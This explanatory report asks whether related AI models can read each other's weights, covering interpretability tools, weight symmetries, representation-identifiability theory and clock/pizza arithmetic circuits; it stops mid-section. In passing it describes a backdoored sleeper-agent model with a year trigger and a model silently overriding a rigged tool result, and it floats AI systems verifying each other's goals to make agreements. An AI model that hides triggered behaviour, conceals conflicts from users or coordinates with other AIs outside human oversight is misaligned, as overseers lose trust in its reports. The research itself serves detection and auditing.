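# Whether a shared architecture and training history make another AI model's weights easier to read

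## What one model needs in order to read another

A trained neural network is stored as a long list of numbers called weights. Reading the weights means working out from them what the network represents, how it computes its answers and what it tends to do. Mechanistic interpretability researchers already attempt this, and they give AI models a growing share of the work. The AI model doing the reading may be closely related to the model it studies, either as a copy with the same weights or as a network trained on the same text. Evidence on whether this relationship makes the weights easier to read comes from several separate lines of research.

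AI systems might make agreements with one another if each could check the other's goals. Similar architectures might make that check easier.

Call the model that does the interpreting (or a tool built on it) the reader, and the model under study the target.

### From a file of numbers to activations

Many open models come in a file format called safetensors. According to its documentation, Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors*, each file begins with eight bytes that give the length of a header, which lists every array of numbers by name, number type, shape and position in the file. The rest of the file is the numbers themselves. A model with eight billion weights at two bytes each takes up about 16 gigabytes. The format allows no executable content, according to PyTorch's *Safetensors*, so anyone who wants to run the model also needs a program that multiplies the arrays in the right order. The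 file also has no labels showing which numbers are related to particular concepts, such as French or honesty.

People can interpret the weights of very small models without running the models. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) studied one-layer versions of the transformer, the architecture behind most modern language models. They removed everything except the attention layers, which move information between words, and multiplied the remaining matrices together to get tables of how much an earlier word in a text raises or lowers the chance of another word coming next. They had much less success with the transformer's other main component, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each position.

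Researchers studying large models nearly always run the model instead of examining its weights directly. They feed in text and record the activations. An activation is the vector of numbers that the network computes at one layer for one piece of input. Most of the evidence on whether relatedness helps one model read another concerns activations, and only a little concerns raw weights.

The activations that matter most here belong to the residual stream. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. Every layer reads from this running vector and adds its own output back in. After layer $\ell$ the vector is therefore a plain sum:

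$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{attention output}_k + \text{MLP output}_k\right)$$

where $h_0$ is the vector for the token itself. Elhage and colleagues compare the stream to a communication channel, since it does no processing of its own and all the layers communicate through it. In small models it has hundreds of dimensions, in large ones up to tens of thousands.

### Features, and three tools for finding them

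A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, usually as a direction in the space of activations. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, add a causal condition: strengthening or suppressing the feature must change the model's behaviour to match. Single neurons make poor features, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. If features are directions, an activation is roughly a weighted sum of them,

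$$h \approx \alpha_1\phi_1 + \alpha_2\phi_2 + \dots$$

and the dot product of $h$ with a direction $\phi_i$ estimates how strongly that feature is present. The survey treats this picture as a useful approximation with known exceptions.

The simplest reading tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to detect one property from a model's activations. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024), as Barez and colleagues describe, used one on a "sleeper agent", a model that behaves normally when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and follows a hidden harmful policy when the year is 2024. They recorded activations for prompts such as a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous, answered once with yes and once with no, and used the difference between the average activations for the two answers as a direction. The prompts contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour, yet scores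 along this direction separated triggered from untriggered inputs with an AUROC above 99% (a random triggered input outscored a random untriggered one more than 99 times in 100). They explained that the two groups of activations lay so far apart that many directions would have separated them. A subtler disposition may be harder to detect.

A probe finds only what its maker thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no such list. It rewrites an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions, and it learns the dictionary by minimising

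$$\|h - D(z)\|^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$$

Here $z$ holds the amount of each entry, $D$ adds the entries up again, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for using many of them. The entries come without names. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) stresses that a person or a model has to supply the names afterwards, by looking at the inputs on which each entry is most active. For example, SAE features in Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6 that correspond to "ends with 91" become active on an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026).

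A verbalizer is a language model that takes in an activation and describes its content in words. In one method that Barez and colleagues cover, Pan and colleagues (2026) recorded an activation while a target model processed an instruction to reply with a touch of triumphant hubris. They then trained a second model on that activation and a question about how the assistant would write. The correct answer was that it would sound self-assured and victorious.

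This kind of training needs examples with known answers. The natural language autoencoder (NLA) is a kind of verbalizer that avoids this requirement because it is trained together with a second model, the reconstructor, which must rebuild the activation from the verbalizer's words alone. In the version by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, both models start as copies of the target. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt, with the activation inserted where a token's vector would normally go, and writes a few short paragraphs. Its reward is higher the closer the reconstructor's vector is to the original activation.

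Plain copies of the target model produced nonsense at first because the target had never received a late-layer activation in place of a token. The researchers therefore trained both copies on text summaries first. After this training, the pair typically explained 30 to 40 percent of the variance in the activations, and reinforcement learning raised that to between 60 and 80 percent.

In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' introductory example, Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". The NLA's text mentioned a rabbit before the model had written any of the second line, and the model then ended that line with "rabbit". The researchers edited the text, changing rabbit to mouse and carrots to cheese, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the target's residual stream. The change worked in roughly half of the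 attempts, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.

NLA explanations also contain false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA named a chronicle that the passage does not mention. The explanations were more reliable about themes than about details. A harder problem is that an explanation can identify an activation without describing it well. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses work by Chalnev, who independently built a similar pair of models. Explanations from that pair retrieved the right activation from among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear probes did better at classifying the same activations. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) therefore sets a more demanding test on the open model Qwen3-8B. An NLA should recover facts that the target can't or won't state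 when asked, such as which of nine native languages the writer of an English essay speaks.

### Circuits, dispositions and goals

A list of features does not show how the model computes with them. A circuit is a set of connected components that carries out one computation in a network. Its nodes may be attention heads, MLP layers or features, and its edges are the flows of information between them.

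The "ends with 91" features come from an example of circuit tracing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a case in which Opus 4.6 had to solve the arithmetic problem with a code tool rigged to return 492. The model answered 491 and did not mention the conflict. The researchers built an attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how much each feature contributes to a particular output. According to the graph, the model had worked out its answer while processing the question, and this earlier result outweighed an "ends in 92" feature from the tool's output. The graph describes a mechanism, but only for one answer to one prompt.

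Dispositions are tendencies that hold across many situations, and goals are the outcomes those tendencies serve. None of the tools above outputs a goal. A successful probe shows that some information is present in the activations, but the model may never use it. An intervention like the mouse edit also shows that the information affects what the model does, at least on that prompt. A reader has to infer goals from many such findings.

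Fraser-Taliente and colleagues came close to carrying out the whole process. They had AI agents investigate a model that Marks and colleagues had deliberately trained to be misaligned in an earlier study. Agents equipped with NLAs found the root cause more effectively than the baselines, and could do so without access to the training data that had produced the misalignment. Because the cause had been planted, the agents' answers could be checked against it, which isn't possible for an ordinary model.

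### What a related reader might gain

Relatedness could help in three ways, and it is easy to run them together.

A reader and a target might share coordinates, features or circuits. If they share coordinates, a given direction represents the same property in both, so probes and SAEs made for the reader would work on the target without translation. If they share features, both represent the same properties, though possibly in different places, so the reader would have its own counterpart for any feature it found in the target. If they share circuits, an account of how the reader computes something would also hold for the target.

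It is possible to share features without sharing coordinates. Imagine two models whose residual streams have only two numbers each. Both represent whether a text is French and whether it is a question. The target stores French as (1, 0) and question as (0, 1). The reader stores the same facts a quarter turn away, French as (0, 1) and question as (−1, 0), and it has a French probe that simply takes the second number. Here is what happens when the reader applies this probe to the target's activations:

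| Text | Activation in the target | Activation in the reader | Reader's French probe, applied to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| French statement | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 (wrong) |
| English question | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | 1 (wrong) |
| French question | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | 1 (right, by luck) |

When applied to the target's activations, the French probe detects questions instead. The reader can correct this without learning a new concept, by rotating each activation by 90 degrees before applying the probe. Every result is then correct.

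Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating a real transformer's entire residual stream, by rotating every matrix that interacts with it, would not change the model's behaviour. This is one of several symmetries that networks have, and it means that the residual stream's axes are arbitrary in theory. They are not quite arbitrary in practice. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, a study from Anthropic, finds that individual coordinates do have special significance and tentatively attributes this to Adam, a common training algorithm that adjusts the size of its updates separately for each dimension. Even so, two models whose axes are both special in this way may represent French along different ones.

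Coordinates can also shift within a single training run. Barez and colleagues note that a probe or SAE trained on one checkpoint (a copy saved partway through training) works less well on another checkpoint of the same model.

Two models can share a feature but compute it with different circuits. Both might represent that an answer ends in 91, for example, when one has added digit by digit and the other has combined a rough estimate with a memorised last digit. Models can also use the same algorithm with different representations. In their survey, Barez and colleagues distinguish weak universality, the claim that separately trained models converge on the same algorithms even if they encode them differently, from strong universality, the claim that the representations themselves converge. They find more support for the weak version. This would be fairly good news for a reader interested in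 goals, since a disposition depends on what a model does with its features, but the reader would still have to find the algorithm in an unfamiliar encoding.

### Degrees of relatedness

Related models range from exact copies to systems that share little beyond some training text. A model's lineage is what its training history shares with another model's: ancestor weights, initialization (the random starting weights), data, data order, and training recipe. A model family is a set of models that one developer releases under one name, such as Llama or Qwen. The table lists relations from closest to most distant.

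| Relation between reader and target | What they share | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Identical weights | Everything in the file | Nothing but the input |
| Two fine-tuned copies of one base model | Architecture, ancestor weights, all the earlier training | The later training |
| Same initialization, different data order | Architecture, starting weights, data | The sequence of training examples |
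| Same architecture and data, different initialization | Architecture, data, recipe | Starting weights, and often the data order as well |
| Same family, another size | Developer, general design, similar data | Number and width of layers, starting weights |
| Another family | Usually the transformer design, and probably much public text | Developer, data mix, recipe, often the way of splitting text into tokens |
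| Another type of architecture | At most the data and the task | The kind of computation itself |

Some of these rows overlap. Two fine-tuned copies are one training run that forked late, and two runs with the same initialization but a different data order are one run that forked at the start. Frankle and colleagues (2020), whose experiment the survey also describes, restarted training from various checkpoints with the data in a new random order. Runs that forked early could end up in quite different solutions, while runs that forked later tended to reach solutions joined by a straight path in weight space along which the model's error hardly rises.

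Two models with identical weights have the same coordinates, features and circuits by definition. Models of different widths cannot share coordinates. For example, the residual stream of Llama 3.1 has 4,096 dimensions in the 8-billion-parameter model and 8,192 in the 70-billion-parameter model, so a probe built for one cannot be applied to the other. Experiments are needed to find out whether such a pair still shares features or circuits, and how much two models of the same shape share any of these if they started from different random weights.

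## What theory predicts about separately trained networks

Two networks can have different weights and still give the same output for every input. Researchers have worked out exact rules for some of the ways those weights can differ.

### Different weights, same function

*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, 2025) defines a symmetry as a change to the weights that leaves the network's function unchanged. The simplest symmetry is to reorder the hidden units, which compute the values between the network's input and output. For example, two networks might each have one input $x$, two hidden units and one output. Each hidden unit multiplies the input by a weight and applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

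| | Weights into the hidden units | Weights out of the hidden units | Output for x = 1 | Output for x = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | (2, −1) | (1, 5) | 2 | 5 |
| Network B | (−1, 2) | (5, 1) | 2 | 5 |
| Average of A and B | (0.5, 0.5) | (3, 3) | 3 | 0 |

A and B are the same network with the units listed in a different order. A reader comparing their weight files entry by entry would find no matches, and averaging the files produces a network that doesn't do what A and B do.

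For a layer with weights $W_1$ and biases $b_1$ that feeds a layer with weights $W_2$, the general rule is

$$W_1' = PW_1, \qquad b_1' = Pb_1, \qquad W_2' = W_2P^\top$$

where $P$ is a permutation matrix, which only reorders. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, count about $10^{3498}$ such reorderings for a network with three layers of 512 units, and about $10^{55109}$ for ResNet50, a common image classifier. Only the random seed decides which of them a training run ends up with.

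A network would have much more freedom in how it represents information if only linear maps came between its layers. Suppose one layer produces a vector $h$ and the next multiplies it by $W$. For any invertible matrix $R$, the first layer could produce $Rh$ instead and the next could multiply it by $WR^{-1}$, with the same result, because $WR^{-1}Rh = Wh$. $R$ could rotate, stretch or shear the representation. The quarter turn in the French example above was one such $R$.

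Element-wise functions such as ReLU remove most of this freedom. For example, applying ReLU to (2, −1) gives (2, 0), and a quarter turn then gives (0, 2). In the opposite order, the quarter turn gives (1, 2), which ReLU leaves unchanged. Because the results differ, rotating the inputs to a ReLU and undoing the rotation afterwards changes the function. We can still reorder units, or scale a unit up by a positive factor and its outgoing weights down by the same factor, without changing the function.

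The residual stream has no ReLU on it, but layers normalise the stream before they read it. Many recent models use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its typical size:

$$N(h) = \frac{h}{\sqrt{\|h\|^2/d + \varepsilon}}$$

where $d$ is the width of the stream and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant. A rotation $Q$ keeps lengths the same, so $N(Qh) = QN(h)$. That is why the rotation of the whole stream that Elhage and colleagues describe is harmless, and *SliceGPT* (2024), a method for shrinking language models, exploits it. A stretch would not be harmless, because it changes lengths.

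The type of normalisation further limits which rotations leave the network's function unchanged. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the coordinates, so rotations are harmless only if they preserve the direction in which all coordinates are equal. SliceGPT avoids this restriction by moving the subtraction into neighbouring matrices. RMSNorm usually has a learned scale for each coordinate, and *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the next matrix can absorb it. This doesn't work in models that also normalise each component's output before adding it to the residual stream, and *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows that a rotation changes the function of these models.

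This list of symmetries is probably incomplete. According to *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2026), how many symmetries a network has in general is still an open question. But the known symmetries are enough to ensure that a weight in one model's file has no particular relation to the weight at the same position in another's, unless the models share an ancestor or someone has aligned them first.

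Copies of one model avoid this problem because they inherit the same ordering of neurons. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of methods for combining models, gives this as the reason fine-tuned copies of one model combine much better than independently trained networks. The survey credits shared initialization in general, which may overstate the benefit of sharing only random starting weights, given what Frankle and colleagues found about runs that split early in training.

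### Lining up two networks

If two runs learned the same units in a different order, it should be possible to match them up. Ainsworth and colleagues tried three methods. The first pairs units that respond alike when both networks are run on the same inputs. The second pairs units with similar weights, without using any inputs. The third starts with the weight-based pairing and refines it by training, so that the average of the two networks performs well.

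Matching by weights is the most interesting of these methods for a reader that has only the weights file. It is hard in principle because the best order of units in one layer depends on the order in neighbouring layers. For networks of more than two layers, the problem is NP-hard (no known fast algorithm always solves it). Ainsworth and colleagues used an approximation that holds all the layers but one fixed, finds the best order for that one, and repeats this across the layers until nothing changes, which takes seconds to minutes.

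To test a match they walked in a straight line from one set of weights to the other and measured the loss, or error, on the way. The loss barrier is the worst loss on this line minus the average loss of the two ends:

$$\max_{0\le\lambda\le1} \mathcal{L}\big((1-\lambda)\Theta_A + \lambda\,\pi(\Theta_B)\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathcal{L}(\Theta_A)+\mathcal{L}(\Theta_B)\big)$$

Here $\Theta_A$ and $\Theta_B$ are the two sets of weights and $\pi$ is the reordering. A barrier of zero is good evidence that the two runs learned nearly the same units, because averaging mismatched units made even the tiny networks above perform worse.

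All three methods brought the barrier to zero for simple networks that classify handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, residual networks of ordinary width still had a barrier after matching, but it shrank to zero as Ainsworth and colleagues made the networks wider. On ImageNet, which has far more varied photographs, matching cut the barrier between two ResNet50 models by 67%. The two networks could also be trained on different data. In one experiment, the first network saw 80% of the examples from one half of the classes and 20% from the other half, and the second saw the reverse. After matching, the average of the two networks had a lower test loss than either one.

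The method fails for narrow networks, for networks early in training and for some learning rates. Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed solutions by hand that no reordering can connect, so matching depends on how people train networks and not on the architecture alone. A barrier that remains after reordering is harder to interpret than a zero barrier, because the two runs may have learned different things or the search may have missed the right order among an enormous number of candidates.

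Transformers are harder to match because all their layers share the residual stream, so a single reordering has to work for the whole stream. *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations* (2024) tested this on MultiBERTs, copies of the language model BERT that started from different random weights. Averaging only the parts connected to the stream gave a barrier of 4.95 without reordering and between 7.3 and 7.6 with the reorderings the matching method chose. A plausible explanation is that the streams of separately trained models differ by a rotation, which a reordering generally can't undo.

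Later work uses rotations. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) fits a single rotation (or reflection) for the stream, a reordering for the neurons of each MLP layer, and something close to a reordering for the attention heads. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) applies this approach to much larger models. Matching by weights gives the two models substantially better common coordinates, but it can leave a visible barrier, and lowering that barrier requires further training of the match.

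### When equal outputs force matching representations

Ainsworth and colleagues suspect that linear maps more general than reorderings connect the layers of separately trained networks. For the last layer there is a theorem to this effect, which Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved for a large class of models. The models in this class turn an input $x$ into a vector $f(x)$, assign a vector $g(y)$ to each possible output $y$, and compute probabilities with a softmax over inner products:

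$$p(y\mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y')\big)}$$

In a language model, $x$ is the text so far, $y$ is the next token, and $f(x)$ is the activation just before the final matrix. GPT-2, GPT-3, and most image classifiers have this form.

The theorem assumes that two models have the same vocabulary, use vectors of the same length $M$, and assign exactly the same probability to every token after every text. It also assumes that there are $M$ pairs of tokens whose difference vectors $g(a)-g(b)$ are linearly independent in both models, meaning that none is a linear combination of the others. This diversity condition requires at least $M+1$ tokens. GPT-2 has about 50,000, and its smallest version uses vectors of length 768, so the condition is easy to meet.

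The proof is short. Divide the probability of token $a$ by the probability of token $b$. The denominators cancel, and since both models give the same ratio, taking logarithms yields

$$\big(g(a)-g(b)\big)\cdot f(x) = \big(g'(a)-g'(b)\big)\cdot f'(x)$$

where the primes mark the second model. With vectors of length one, if the first model's token vectors differ by 3 and its activation is 2, both sides equal 6. A second model whose token vectors differ by 1 then has no choice about its activation, which must be 6. In $M$ dimensions, write one such equation for each of the $M$ pairs and collect the difference vectors as the columns of matrices $L$ and $L'$:

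$$L^\top f(x) = L'^\top f'(x) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad f'(x) = (L'^\top)^{-1}L^\top f(x)$$

The matrix on the right does not depend on $x$, so the same linear map converts the first model's final activations into the second's for every text.

This argument does not depend on architecture. $f$ can be a transformer or a recurrent network, as long as the two models make the same predictions.

Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, dropped the assumptions that the models have equal width and meet the diversity condition. Their conclusion is weaker, because a linear map connects only the parts of the activations that affect the predictions, and the rest can differ in any way.

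Suppose that a linear probe on a model's final activations can recover how the model would answer if someone appended the question "Is the text written in English?" Marconato and colleagues also showed that, under conditions they specify, either every model with the same predictions has such a probe or none does. So if the reader and target make the same predictions, finding such a probe on the reader's activations would show that one exists for the target, though the reader would still have to find the direction in the target's activations.

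Real language models break several of the assumptions. Marconato and colleagues point out that two models would make identical predictions if both matched the true distribution of text exactly. They add that a model of fixed width may be unable to match it, and that a softmax gives every string a nonzero probability, even strings that never occur. Models from different developers also often have different vocabularies. Marconato and colleagues expect their result to extend to the tokens that two vocabularies share, but they have not proved it.

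The theorem doesn't cover the middle layers, where most interpretability work takes place, and this is probably its biggest gap for anyone trying to read a network. Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences, using a measure of how well linear maps can line up two sets of activations. The last layers agreed much more closely than the three earlier layers they tested, as the theorem would suggest. This isn't encouraging for someone who wants to read the earlier layers.

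### Nearly equal outputs

No two separately trained models make exactly the same predictions. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that nearly equal predictions do not guarantee nearly matching representations.

The construction starts with a model whose output vectors $g(y)$ all have the same length $\rho$. A second model shuffles which label gets which vector, and moves the activations so that each input still points at its correct label. When $\rho$ is large, the softmax gives almost all the probability to the best label, so the shuffling hardly affects the outputs. But it does change which labels are neighbours, and no linear map can undo that. As $\rho$ rose from 3 to 18 in a simulation, the KL divergence between the models' outputs (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ)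 fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The correlation between the two sets of activations after the best linear alignment, which would be 1 for a perfect match, never exceeded 0.001.

This proves that such pairs exist, but not that training produces them. Nielsen and colleagues did find something similar in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. In one run, the activations for trucks lay between those for automobiles and ships, and in another, between those for automobiles and horses. The test losses were almost the same, 1.19 and 1.18, but the correlation was only 0.55. However, the KL divergence between the two classifiers was about 1.1, which is not small, and the researchers had limited the final representation to two dimensions, which leaves little room to separate ten classes. I expect a layer with thousands of dimensions to leave more room for every class to stay near the classes it resembles.

 

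Nielsen and colleagues define a stricter measure of closeness that does give a guarantee. Their distance compares log-probabilities across all labels, so disagreements about very unlikely outputs also count. If this distance is at most $\varepsilon$, the dissimilarity of the representations is at most $2M\varepsilon$, where $M$ is the representation's width. Dissimilarity can't exceed 1, so the bound is only informative when $\varepsilon$ is below $1/(2M)$, which is about 0.00012 at a width of 4,096. Even the CIFAR-10 classifiers, with $M=2$, were not close enough for the bound to apply.

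For language models, this suggests that agreement on the likely next token is weak evidence of matching representations. Usually only a few tokens are plausible, and two models can agree on those while ranking the tens of thousands of others differently.

### Why networks might converge anyway

The informal case for convergence begins with the data, because two models that learn to predict the same text have to pick up many of the same regularities. The closer each model gets to the true distribution of text, the closer the pair gets to meeting the theorem's conditions.

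A second argument is that if training favors simple solutions, separately trained networks should tend to reach similar ones, because there may be far fewer simple solutions than complicated ones. For example, a network that reuses one representation of a concept is simpler than a network with a separate rule for every case. In experiments, wider networks agree more. Roeder and colleagues found that similarity rose as they increased the number of hidden units from 64 to 8,192, and Nielsen and colleagues found the same trend in small classifiers between widths of 16 and 256. Wide networks were also the ones that Ainsworth and colleagues could align. Any preference for simple solutions therefore seems to come from the training process rather than from lack of space, which would make small networks agree most. The Platonic representation hypothesis extends the trend to large models and predicts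 that they will agree increasingly as they improve.

According to the idea of natural abstractions, very different learners may arrive at the same summaries of the world because those summaries are so useful. *Natural Latents* (2025) makes this precise with two conditions on a hidden variable. Once the variable is known, the parts of what an observer sees must provide no further information about each other. The observer must also be able to recover the variable when one of the parts is missing.

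The bias of a coin is an example. After a thousand flips, either half of the record is enough to estimate the bias well, and someone who knows the bias learns nothing about the second half from the first. Two agents who predict the flips equally well may describe the coin in different terms, but if one agent's description meets both conditions, it can be worked out from the other's. *Natural Latents* proves that the conditions are necessary and sufficient for a guarantee of this kind. It argues more loosely that systems that have limited bandwidth or must cope with missing inputs will tend to represent such variables. The guarantee is only that a translation exists, so the agents still have to find out which of their terms correspond.

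Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, doubt that good behaviour implies well-organised internal representations. Their "fractured entangled representation" hypothesis is that ordinary training tends to split the information about one concept into redundant pieces and mix them with pieces of other concepts, so that behaviours that should be independent affect one another.

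Two models could both always get grammar right but represent it differently. One represents "the subject is plural" once and uses that for both verbs and pronouns, while the other has learned a separate copy for each. Nobody could tell them apart on ordinary text. Suppressing the plural feature in the first model would change both its verbs and its pronouns, but suppressing the copy used for verbs in the second would change only its verbs. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the hypothesis as a gap between models that agree in their outputs and models that also agree under intervention.

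The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because natural latents concern which information a model must contain, while fracturing concerns how the model arranges it. A probe could succeed on both of the grammar models, even though a reader that assumed each one had the same circuits as itself would be wrong about one of them. If every run fractured in its own way, no reordering could have brought the barrier to zero, so the alignment results count against that idea, at least in wide image classifiers. The results don't settle whether runs fracture in the same way.

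### Predictions for each degree of relatedness

Put together, these results give a rough forecast for each relation between reader and target.

| Relation between reader and target | What theory predicts |
|---|---|
| Identical weights | Every direction and circuit carries over unchanged |
| Two fine-tuned copies of one base model | Both inherit the same order of units and the same axes. No theorem limits how far later training moves them |
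| Same initialization, different data order | Both start with the same order of units, but they may drift apart early in training |
| Same architecture and data, different initialization | Weights need alignment first. Final activations should be roughly related by a linear map if the predictions agree closely, even for unlikely tokens |
| Same family, another size | No reordering or rotation can match the weights. A linear map can still connect the parts of the final activations that affect predictions |
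| Another family | As for another size, but at most for the tokens that both vocabularies contain |
| Another type of architecture | The theorem about final activations still applies if both models end in a softmax of the same form. It implies nothing about circuits |

Theory predicts that the largest difference comes from whether two models have a common ancestor. If they don't, it predicts that shared architecture matters less than one might expect. Architecture determines whether their weights can be aligned at all, but the relation between their final activations depends on their predictions, and so mostly on the data and how well each model has learned it.

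A linear map between two models' residual streams, where one exists, has far fewer parameters than the models themselves. For streams of width 4,096, it has $4{,}096^2 = 16{,}777{,}216$ entries, about 0.2% of the weights of an eight-billion-parameter model. A pure rotation has about half as many free parameters, roughly 8.4 million. Each token position in a text that both models process gives one pair of activations, which supplies 4,096 equations. Without noise, 4,096 linearly independent pairs would determine the map exactly, but real activations require more. If the two models differed only by a rotation of the residual stream, one map would work for every layer. Separately trained models may differ in other ways, and a reader may then have to learn a new map for each layer it reads.

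## Small networks that learn different algorithms from the same data

Theory does not settle whether networks from two training runs on the same data compute their answers in the same way. Researchers have checked this in networks small enough to analyze completely. The tasks come from arithmetic and algebra, so they know every possible input and its correct answer. These networks are also among the few that people have interpreted from the raw weights.

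### Clock and pizza

Modular addition is addition on a clock face. On a 12-hour clock, 8 + 6 = 2. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers to do this with 59 numbers instead of 12, which gives 59² = 3,481 possible pairs of inputs. Each network trained on a random 80% of the pairs. The researchers kept only the runs that got all the remaining pairs right, so every network they compared had learned the task.

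The first networks came in two designs, one with ordinary attention and one with constant attention, which adds the vectors for the two inputs in the same way whatever the inputs are. In both designs, the vectors that networks learned for the 59 numbers often lay on circles. On a circle with frequency $k$, the number $a$ sits at the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/p$ and $p$ is how many numbers there are. An everyday clock has $p=12$ and $k=1$, which puts consecutive hours 30 degrees apart. With $k=5$ they would be 150 degrees apart, and each hour would still have its own position.

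The network with ordinary attention added the two angles, as a person reading a clock does. Nanda and colleagues (2023) had already found this "clock" algorithm in similar networks. For 8 + 6, the angles are 240 and 180 degrees. They add up to 420, which is a full turn plus 60 degrees, and 60 degrees is the position of 2. Adding angles stored as coordinates requires multiplication. If $\theta_a$ and $\theta_b$ are the two angles, then

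$$\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b) = \cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b$$

and attention can supply the products.

The network with constant attention instead averages the two points, a method Zhong and colleagues call the "pizza" algorithm. The midpoint of 8 and 6 lies inside the circle, in the direction of 210 degrees. Other pairs that sum to 2 have their midpoints on the same line through the centre, at either 30 or 210 degrees. The lines for the different answers cut the disc into slices, and the network must determine which slice contains the midpoint. This requires only absolute values, which two ReLUs can compute, since $|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$. The approximation $|\cos t| - |\sin t| \approx \cos 2t$ then doubles the midpoint's angle, which again gives 420 degrees.

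A network gives every possible answer $c$ a score, or logit, and the highest score wins. For a single circle, the scores are

$$Q_{\text{clock}} = \cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big)$$

$$Q_{\text{pizza}} = \left|\cos\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big)$$

The extra factor in the pizza formula is the midpoint's distance from the centre. On the 12-hour clock with $k=1$, it works out like this:

| Sum | Difference between inputs | Clock score, right answer | Pizza score, right answer | Pizza's lead over the nearest wrong answer |
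|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 + 4 = 8 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.13 |
| 8 + 6 = 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.12 |
| 9 + 4 = 1 | 5 | 1 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| 7 + 1 = 8 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The pizza signal vanishes when the two inputs are opposite each other on the circle. The midpoints for 1 + 7, 2 + 8 and 3 + 9 are all at the centre, but the answers modulo 12 are 8, 10 and 0, so the midpoint can't be used to distinguish them.

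No two of 59 numbers evenly spaced around a circle are exactly opposite, but some come close, and the network handles those pairs worst. Using several circles with different frequencies reduces the problem. In the pizza network that Zhong and colleagues examined most closely, the three main circles had frequencies 3, 17 and 44. The weakest pairs differ by 10 or 49 on the first circle, 26 or 33 on the second, and 2 or 57 on the third, so the other circles can compensate where one is weak. When the researchers cut the number vectors down to one circle, the network got 32.8% of sums right. With three circles it got 91.4%, while the clock network got 100%.

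Zhong and colleagues fitted the clock and pizza formulas to the pizza network's scores, one circle at a time. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the clock formula about 75%. A reader model that used the clock algorithm itself, and expected the target to do the same, could easily mistake the 75% fit for a correct explanation plus some noise.

### What tips a run one way or the other

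To find out what decides between the algorithms, Zhong and colleagues introduced an "attention rate" $\alpha$ that blends ordinary attention $M$ with constant attention $J$:

$$M' = \alpha M + (1-\alpha)J$$

The researchers trained many networks with attention rates $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Networks with a low attention rate learned the pizza algorithm, those with a high one learned the clock algorithm, and the transition was sharp. Wider networks needed a higher attention rate to learn the clock algorithm. The researchers attribute this to extra width making the linear layers more capable but helping attention less.

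These settings affect which algorithm a network is likely to learn, but they don't determine it. After several tries, Zhong and colleagues trained a network with width 1,024 and full attention that met their definition of a pizza. In another network with full attention, a pizza-like pattern appeared early in training and then faded. They also suggest that some networks are hybrids, with some circles working as clocks and others as pizzas.

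Researchers can tell a clock network from a pizza network without tracing its internal connections, by checking whether the score for the right answer depends on the difference between the inputs. Their measure runs from 0 (the difference fully explains the score) to 1 (it explains none of it), and was 0.17 for their pizza network and 0.85 for their clock network.

A reader that knew only these two algorithms would still fail on most of the networks. By a strict test of circularity, only 34% of the one-layer transformers had circular number vectors, as did 10%, 12% and 6% of those with two, three and four layers. Some of the others had arranged the numbers along a line or a curve in three dimensions, and Zhong and colleagues left their algorithms for later study. Even a small design change, placing the two input vectors side by side instead of adding them, produced far fewer circles in a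 simple network without attention. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024), a study of how networks learn modular addition, also found the pizza algorithm, so it isn't specific to one research group's setup.

### A dispute about shuffles

Modular addition is one example of a group, a set of things with a rule for combining any two of them, where every combination can be undone. The 120 ways to shuffle five cards form another group, called $S_5$, in which two shuffles combine by doing one after the other. A network trained on $S_5$ receives two shuffles and has to predict the single shuffle that gives the same result.

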